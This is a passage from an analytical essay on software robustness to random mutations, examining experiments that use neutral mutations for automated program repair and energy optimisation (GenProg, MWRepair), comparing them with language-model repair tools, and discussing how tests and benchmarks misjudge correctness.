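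Later accounts are less cautious. Schulte's dissertation places the software rates in the range thought to support evolution in organisms. *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective on GenProg that Forrest co-wrote, describes the rates as comparable to what has been observed in some biological systems.

Schulte and colleagues conjecture that programmers made software robust through inadvertent selection, by keeping and reusing over decades the code that survived other developers' edits, hacks and accidents. Le Goues and colleagues point out that software development has all the ingredients of Darwinian evolution. Developers create variation when they change a line or combine two libraries, and people provide both selection and inheritance when they copy successful software and let the rest fall out of use.

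These ingredients make evolution possible, but they don't show that evolution made software robust to random edits. Programmers rarely edit at random, and they usually fix a broken version instead of abandoning it, so the mechanism behind the insertion-sort walk should be much weaker in real development. It is perhaps more plausible that the robustness is a by-product of selection for something else. Some biologists think organisms became robust to mutations because selection favored those that could cope with varied environments. Programmers similarly favor software that copes with unexpected inputs, which might also make it more tolerant of mutations.

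Petke, Clark and Langdon (2021), in *Software Robustness*, offer a rival explanation that does not require a history of selection. They argue that a disturbance can fade before it reaches the output if later code discards information. For example, if a program computes a number and then prints only whether it is positive, a mutation that changes the number from 7 to 9 does not change the output. They measure the loss of information as a fall in entropy over all executions of the later code. They theorize that some loss is necessary for a disturbance to vanish, and that a greater loss makes this more likely.

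Langdon, Petke and Clark (2021), in *Dissipative Polynomials*, add that changes deep inside a program typically have no visible effect even with many tests, while shallow changes are easier to detect. Hardware errors provide some further evidence of robustness, since no programmer selected code for its response to them. In a study by Cho, cited on the blog Shape of Code, over 80% of radiation-induced bit flips had no detectable effect on a program's behavior, although Dijkstra had used a single changed bit as his example of fragility.

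The selection conjecture does not easily explain why the textbook sorting programs have a robustness of about 27%. These programs exist to illustrate an algorithm, so they have had little of the maintenance that is supposed to select for robustness. Programmers have copied and refined the algorithms for decades, which could count as selection, but by that standard almost any code has been selected, and the conjecture becomes hard to test.

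Information loss explains sorting more easily. Five different numbers can be arranged in 120 orders, all of which produce the same sorted list. If a mutation makes an early pass of bubble sort misplace two numbers, later passes can correct the error. A mutation that overwrites a 7 with a 6 would still change the output, because sorting discards the original order of the numbers but keeps their values.

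This explanation doesn't cover every neutral mutation. The 14 neutral variants of bubble sort that produced different whitespace or return values passed because the tests ignored those differences. Petke and colleagues' theory can include these cases only if the test's pass-or-fail result counts as another step that discards information. That would bring the theory close to the mutation testers' view that the robustness comes partly from the tests.

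The two explanations can both be true. Information loss would describe how a program absorbs a mutation, and selection would explain why programmers ended up with programs that do so. Wilke and Adami make the same distinction for organisms, where their theory explains why robustness evolves but not how a genome achieves it. The systems programs may score higher than the sorting programs because they have longer histories, more layers of code, or weaker tests, so their scores can't separate the two explanations. A better experiment would compare old, widely copied code with new code that does the same job, using the same test suite for both. Le Goues and colleagues still list the reason for software's robustness as an unanswered question.

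## Experiments that use neutral mutations to repair and improve programs

If neutral mutations make software evolvable, a search that uses them should find useful variants more often than one that does not. Forrest and her colleagues have tested this mostly by fixing bugs, and once by reducing programs' energy use.

### Fixing bugs before anyone finds them

Schulte and colleagues put five artificial bugs into each of 11 systems programs, modeled on common programming mistakes such as a missing condition or a wrong parameter. For each bug, they wrote a test that exposes it and set that test aside. They then made 5,000 neutral variants of each buggy program, each with a single source-level mutation, judging neutrality only by the program's ordinary tests. They ran the hidden tests on these variants.

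For 12 of the 55 bugs, at least one variant passed the hidden test. Those 12 bugs came from eight of the programs. A total of 207 variants fixed a bug, but 176 of them were variants of lighttpd, bzip and jansson. Searching up to 20,000 variants did not improve the results, so a single mutation probably could not fix most of the other 43 bugs.

Any single mutation that fixes a bug without breaking a test is neutral by definition, so finding the fixes among the neutral variants was expected. The frequency of fixes, about one variant in 266, is more informative. Every variant was one mutation from the original, so the experiment does not test whether drifting along a neutral network helps.

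Only 12% of the fixes changed code within five lines of the bug. Schulte and colleagues call the other 88% compensatory, borrowing the term for natural mutations that offset a fault elsewhere in the genome. Some may well be compensatory, but the experiment checked for each bug with a single hidden test, and a distant edit can pass one test by disabling the feature that leads to the bug. The team reports no manual review of the fixes and concedes that the experiment does not address the effect of weak test suites.

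They propose running several variants side by side and treating any disagreement as a sign of a bug. At the rates they found, a random group of ten variants would include one with a fix less than 4% of the time, so the group would have to be large or carefully chosen. Variants with the fix would also be a small minority, so a majority vote would select the buggy output.

The team added ten more bugs to one program, potion, and found that the number of bugs fixed rose almost linearly with the number present (a correlation of 0.95). The paper's boldest claim is that, if the same relationship held in larger projects, 5,000 variants could fix as many as 9,000 of the 18,165 bugs reported in Eclipse and 1,000 of the 2,013 reported in Firefox.

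This is hard to believe. A count of fixed bugs tends to rise as the list of bugs grows, so the high correlation is weak evidence. Potion also had one of the better repair rates, with two of its original five bugs fixed, compared with 22% of bugs overall. To fix 9,000 different bugs, the 5,000 mutations would have to fix an average of nearly two bugs each that no other mutation fixed. In potion, ten variants that each fixed at least one bug together fixed an average of only 1.7 different bugs.

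### Combining many neutral mutations

*Evolving Software* (Renzullo, Weimer and Forrest, 2023) describes MWRepair, a repair algorithm that applies many neutral mutations at once. It does most of its computation before anyone reports a bug, generating random mutations with GenProg's operators, running the program's tests on each one separately, and keeping the neutral ones in a pool.

When someone supplies a test that exposes a bug, MWRepair chooses a number n, applies n random mutations from the pool to the original program and runs the tests. If the mutated program passes every test, including the new one, the mutations form a patch, and MWRepair removes any that the patch does not need. Otherwise it tries again. MWRepair keeps a weight for each range of n, raises that weight by 5% whenever a combination from the range leaves the old tests passing, and chooses ranges with higher weights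 more often. This standard learning method is called multiplicative weights update, which is the "MW" in the tool's name.

The team's main example is `units`, a program of about 1,000 lines that converts measurements and crashes on some inputs. GenProg's operators allow 41,344 mutations to the tested code in `units`, and 14,726 of them (35.6%) are neutral. The team drew 10,000 random sets of these neutral mutations for each set size from 1 to 1,000. With 190 mutations applied together, half of the programs still passed the old tests.

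The best n depends on two opposing effects. Adding mutations makes it more likely that one of them is the fix, and also more likely that some combination breaks the program. Suppose that each neutral mutation has a small chance a of fixing the bug, and that the share of programs that survive n mutations is e^(−bn). Then

chance of a patch ≈ a × n × e^(−bn)

The curve peaks where its slope, a × e^(−bn) × (1 − bn), is zero, which is at n = 1/b. For `units`, half of the programs survive at n = 190, so b = ln 2 ÷ 190, or about 0.00365, and the peak should be at n = 274. The team observed it at 271. By the same formula, patches should be about 101 times as common at the peak as among single mutations. The observed rates were 2.2% and 0.022%, a ratio of 99.5.

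Such a close fit is a little surprising. The data suggest that each added mutation breaks about 0.4% of the surviving programs, however many mutations they already have. If programs broke only because pairs of mutations conflict, each new mutation would be riskier than the last, since it could conflict with any of those already there, and the peak would be at about 161.

The significance of surviving 190 mutations depends on how thorough the tests are. A test suite as small as those in the early GenProg studies would miss a lot of damage in a 1,000-line program.

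The learning step is less convincing than the formula. In the published pseudocode, the algorithm rewards a range of n whenever combinations in that range pass the old tests. Small combinations pass most often, so this rule on its own favors small n, whereas the best n maximizes the survival rate multiplied by n. The results for one bug in the compression program gzip fit this reading. Finding a patch would take about 370 test runs with single mutations and about 13 with combinations of the best size. MWRepair averaged 36, which is a large improvement over single mutations, but the gain may come mostly from trying combinations of many sizes.

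#### The cost of the pool

GenProg patched `units` in only 7% of its runs, while MWRepair patched it every time, using an average of 83 test runs. Renzullo and colleagues report that GenProg needed 376 test runs per success, but their calculation gives the number per attempt. Counting failed attempts, GenProg needed about 5,400 per success. MWRepair's 83 excludes the test runs used to build its pool of mutations, and testing all 41,344 mutations takes one run each. With a full pool, MWRepair would therefore use fewer test runs in total than GenProg after about eight bugs of this kind.

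The pool is reusable only if neutral mutations stay neutral while developers keep changing the program. Renzullo and colleagues examined this in four of the five Java projects in their benchmark, using mutations from another repair tool, TBar. For each neutral mutation, they measured how long the code it touches had gone unchanged when developers fixed the bug. In every project, more than half of the mutations were in code at least a year old, and in the Time library most were in code more than six years old.

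The team measured the age of code, but did not apply old mutations to later versions of a program and run the later tests. A mutation in an untouched line can stop being neutral when someone adds a test or changes a function that depends on that line, so the ages are only indirect evidence of how long a pool of neutral mutations would last.

#### Weaker results in Java

Combining mutations helped much less in Java than in C. For seven bugs in C programs, patches were between 17 and 99.5 times as common at the peak as among single mutations, with an average of 42.4. For ten randomly chosen Java bugs, the average was 6.9. Four of those ten had their peak at a single mutation, so combining mutations brought no benefit for them.

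Two neutral mutations are about twice as likely to include a fix as one. For repairs to be most common at one mutation, adding a second would have to break the program at least half the time, which would be surprising for mutations that are harmless on their own. The peak could also be noise, because the team generated 10,000 mutated programs for each Java bug, compared with at least a million for each C bug, and patches for some of the Java bugs are as rare as one in a thousand.

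### Patches and correct repairs

Renzullo and colleagues ran MWRepair on 357 bugs from Defects4J, a standard collection of real bugs in Java programs. They compared its results with those published for two Java versions of GenProg. They counted a patch as a repair if it behaved the same as the human fix.

| Tool | Bugs patched | Bugs repaired | Repaired, of those patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| MWRepair | 54 | 16 | 30% |
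| jGenProg | 21 | 6 | 29% |
| GenProg-A | 30 | 2 | 7% |

MWRepair repaired more bugs than either of the others, and the differences are statistically significant. But its patches were no more likely to be correct than jGenProg's. The 16 repairs include two that the team's reviewers considered mere patches but counted as repairs for consistency with earlier studies. MWRepair also had up to 10,000 test runs per bug to build its pool, on top of its search budget of 1,000.

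MWRepair produced nine patches for Lang 50, a bug in a library that formats dates. All nine changed the same two functions as the human fix. One made exactly the human change, and another made it in a slightly different place. Most of the others exploited gaps in the tests, for instance by putting a harmless statement in place of code that correctly reports an error. Researchers call such patches overfitted, because they pass the tests without fixing the fault.

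Lang 50 is also one of MWRepair's best results, because no earlier tool had repaired it. The repair needs two mutations in different places. MWRepair found patches of this kind for four bugs, and three were correct. These repairs most resemble the biological argument, in which a neutral change makes a later improvement possible. They also agree with the team's earlier finding that epistasis produces fixes that single mutations cannot.

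After MWRepair removed the unnecessary mutations, most patches had only one or two left. One patch for a bug called Closure 19 went from 127 mutations to one, because the other 126 did not contribute to the repair. In such cases, neutrality lets one test check many candidate mutations at once because the useless ones do no harm, much as a laboratory can test pooled blood samples together. This benefit of robustness differs from the mechanism in the models of Wagner and Draghi, where neutral mutations change which new variants are within reach.

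### Comparison with language models

Current repair tools based on language models fix far more bugs. In *DebugRepair* (Wu, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a model inserts print statements into the faulty code, runs it, and uses the recorded values to revise its patch. With DeepSeek-V3, the tool correctly fixed 295 Defects4J bugs. It was tested on a larger version of the benchmark than Renzullo and colleagues used, but that cannot explain the gap between 295 fixes and 16.

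The models' patches are also more often correct. In *Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models in Automated Program Repair* (2025), the best of four open models patched 70 of 228 bugs from the newer part of Defects4J, and 50 of these patches (71%) were correct, compared with 30% of MWRepair's.

Part of the lead may come from memorization, since the bugs and their fixes are public. *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) cites evidence that the text of Defects4J is unusually predictable to several models, which suggests memorization but does not prove it. Memorization is unlikely to explain the whole lead, though. *CausalRepair* (2026) used a version of the benchmark whose code was rewritten to look different but behave the same. The tool still repaired 289 bugs, while DeepSeek-V3 without the tool repaired 97.

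Random mutation is therefore no longer a competitive way to fix bugs, at least on this benchmark. This result is not evidence against the robustness of software, because a model that makes well-chosen edits depends less on a program's tolerance of bad ones. Renzullo and colleagues designed MWRepair to combine edits from other tools, but tested it only with GenProg's mutations.

### Reducing energy use

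Robustness could also help to improve programs that already work. In *Post-compiler Software Optimization for Reducing Energy* (2014), Schulte, Dorn and colleagues evolved the assembly code of eight benchmark programs to use less energy. Their method mutates and recombines variants, heavily penalizes any that fail a test, and ranks the rest by estimated energy use, calculated from the processor's event counters. After about 262,000 evaluations, the team measured the best variant's energy use with a meter at the wall socket.

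Energy use fell by an average of 20% across an AMD server and an Intel desktop. Much of this came from one program, a financial model called blackscholes, whose energy use fell by 92% on AMD and 86% on Intel. The benchmark's designers had wrapped it in a loop that repeats the same calculation to make it run longer, and the evolved versions skip the repeats. Without blackscholes, the average saving is about 10%. On the Intel machine, energy use did not fall for five of the eight programs.

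The portfolio-pricing program swaptions is a better example of evolvability. The savings were 42% on AMD and 34% on Intel. On AMD, they came from many scattered edits rather than a single edit or small group of edits. These edits shifted the position of the code in memory, which apparently helped the processor predict which instructions would come next. A search can accumulate such small gains only if most of the edits leave the program's output intact.

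The team also compared each optimized program with its original on about 100 new tests. All the optimized versions had passed the tests that guided the search, so they were neutral by the usual definition, but only 12 of the 16 passed all the new tests. The fluid simulation fluidanimate passed only 6% on AMD and 31% on Intel, and the video encoder x264 passed 27% on AMD.

### Tests as judges of correctness

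The repair and energy experiments both depend on how well tests represent what a program should do. In their 2025 retrospective on GenProg, Le Goues and colleagues accept that tests are only partial evidence, and that someone can always write a program that passes them but fails the full specification. They still defend using tests, because tests let GenProg work on ordinary software that has no formal specification.

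They also argue that the usual remedy, comparing a patch with the human fix, is probably too strict. One GenProg patch for the directory server openldap removed a faulty loop that handles very large request tags. Unlike the human fix, the patch limits the server to 127 tags. But openldap defines only 30, so the two versions behave identically in practice.

A case from Wu and colleagues supports this, though they present it as an example of a wrong patch. A plotting function turns a value into a shade of gray between 0 and 255. It restricts the value to a legal range but then calculates the shade from the unrestricted value, so a value of −0.5 gives a shade of −127 and the program crashes. The human fix calculates the shade from the restricted value. A language model's patch restricts the shade instead, which Wu and colleagues call incorrect because it hides the cause. But raising −127 to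 the legal minimum gives 0, the same shade as the human fix. The shade rises steadily with the value, so the two fixes should agree on every input if the patch restricts the shade at both ends.

Tests can be too strict in the same way. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming tasks that language model developers widely used to measure progress. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 tasks that one of the company's models had often failed, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution doesn't need. For example, one task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails.

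The 138 tasks were not a random sample, and the flawed ones make up about 16% of the full set. Still, they are real cases of tests narrower than the specification rejecting correct programs, a problem Schulte and colleagues had described in their dispute with mutation testing. A later OpenAI audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks in a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken. Some of the benchmark's tests are too strict, and others are so loose that incomplete fixes pass.

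Le Goues and colleagues think the standard for a patch should depend on how it will be used. If a web server is under attack and no operator is available, a patch that deletes a rarely used feature may be acceptable. If a developer will review the patch, even a wrong one can be a useful hint. Their impression from talking with developers in industry is that people have become more willing to accept and correct slightly wrong suggestions since tools like ChatGPT appeared. They cite a 2024 study in which correct suggestions helped people with debugging much more than overfitted ones hurt them. They expect that training developers to judge patches will become more important as AI writes more code.

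They also discuss using repair methods on AI models themselves, and expect this to be harder than repairing ordinary programs. The models are very large and people cannot easily interpret them, so it is unclear how a human should supervise a repair. Repairs are also harder to check, because a training set often defines what a model should do, and it is harder to turn into a standard of correctness than a test suite or a specification.
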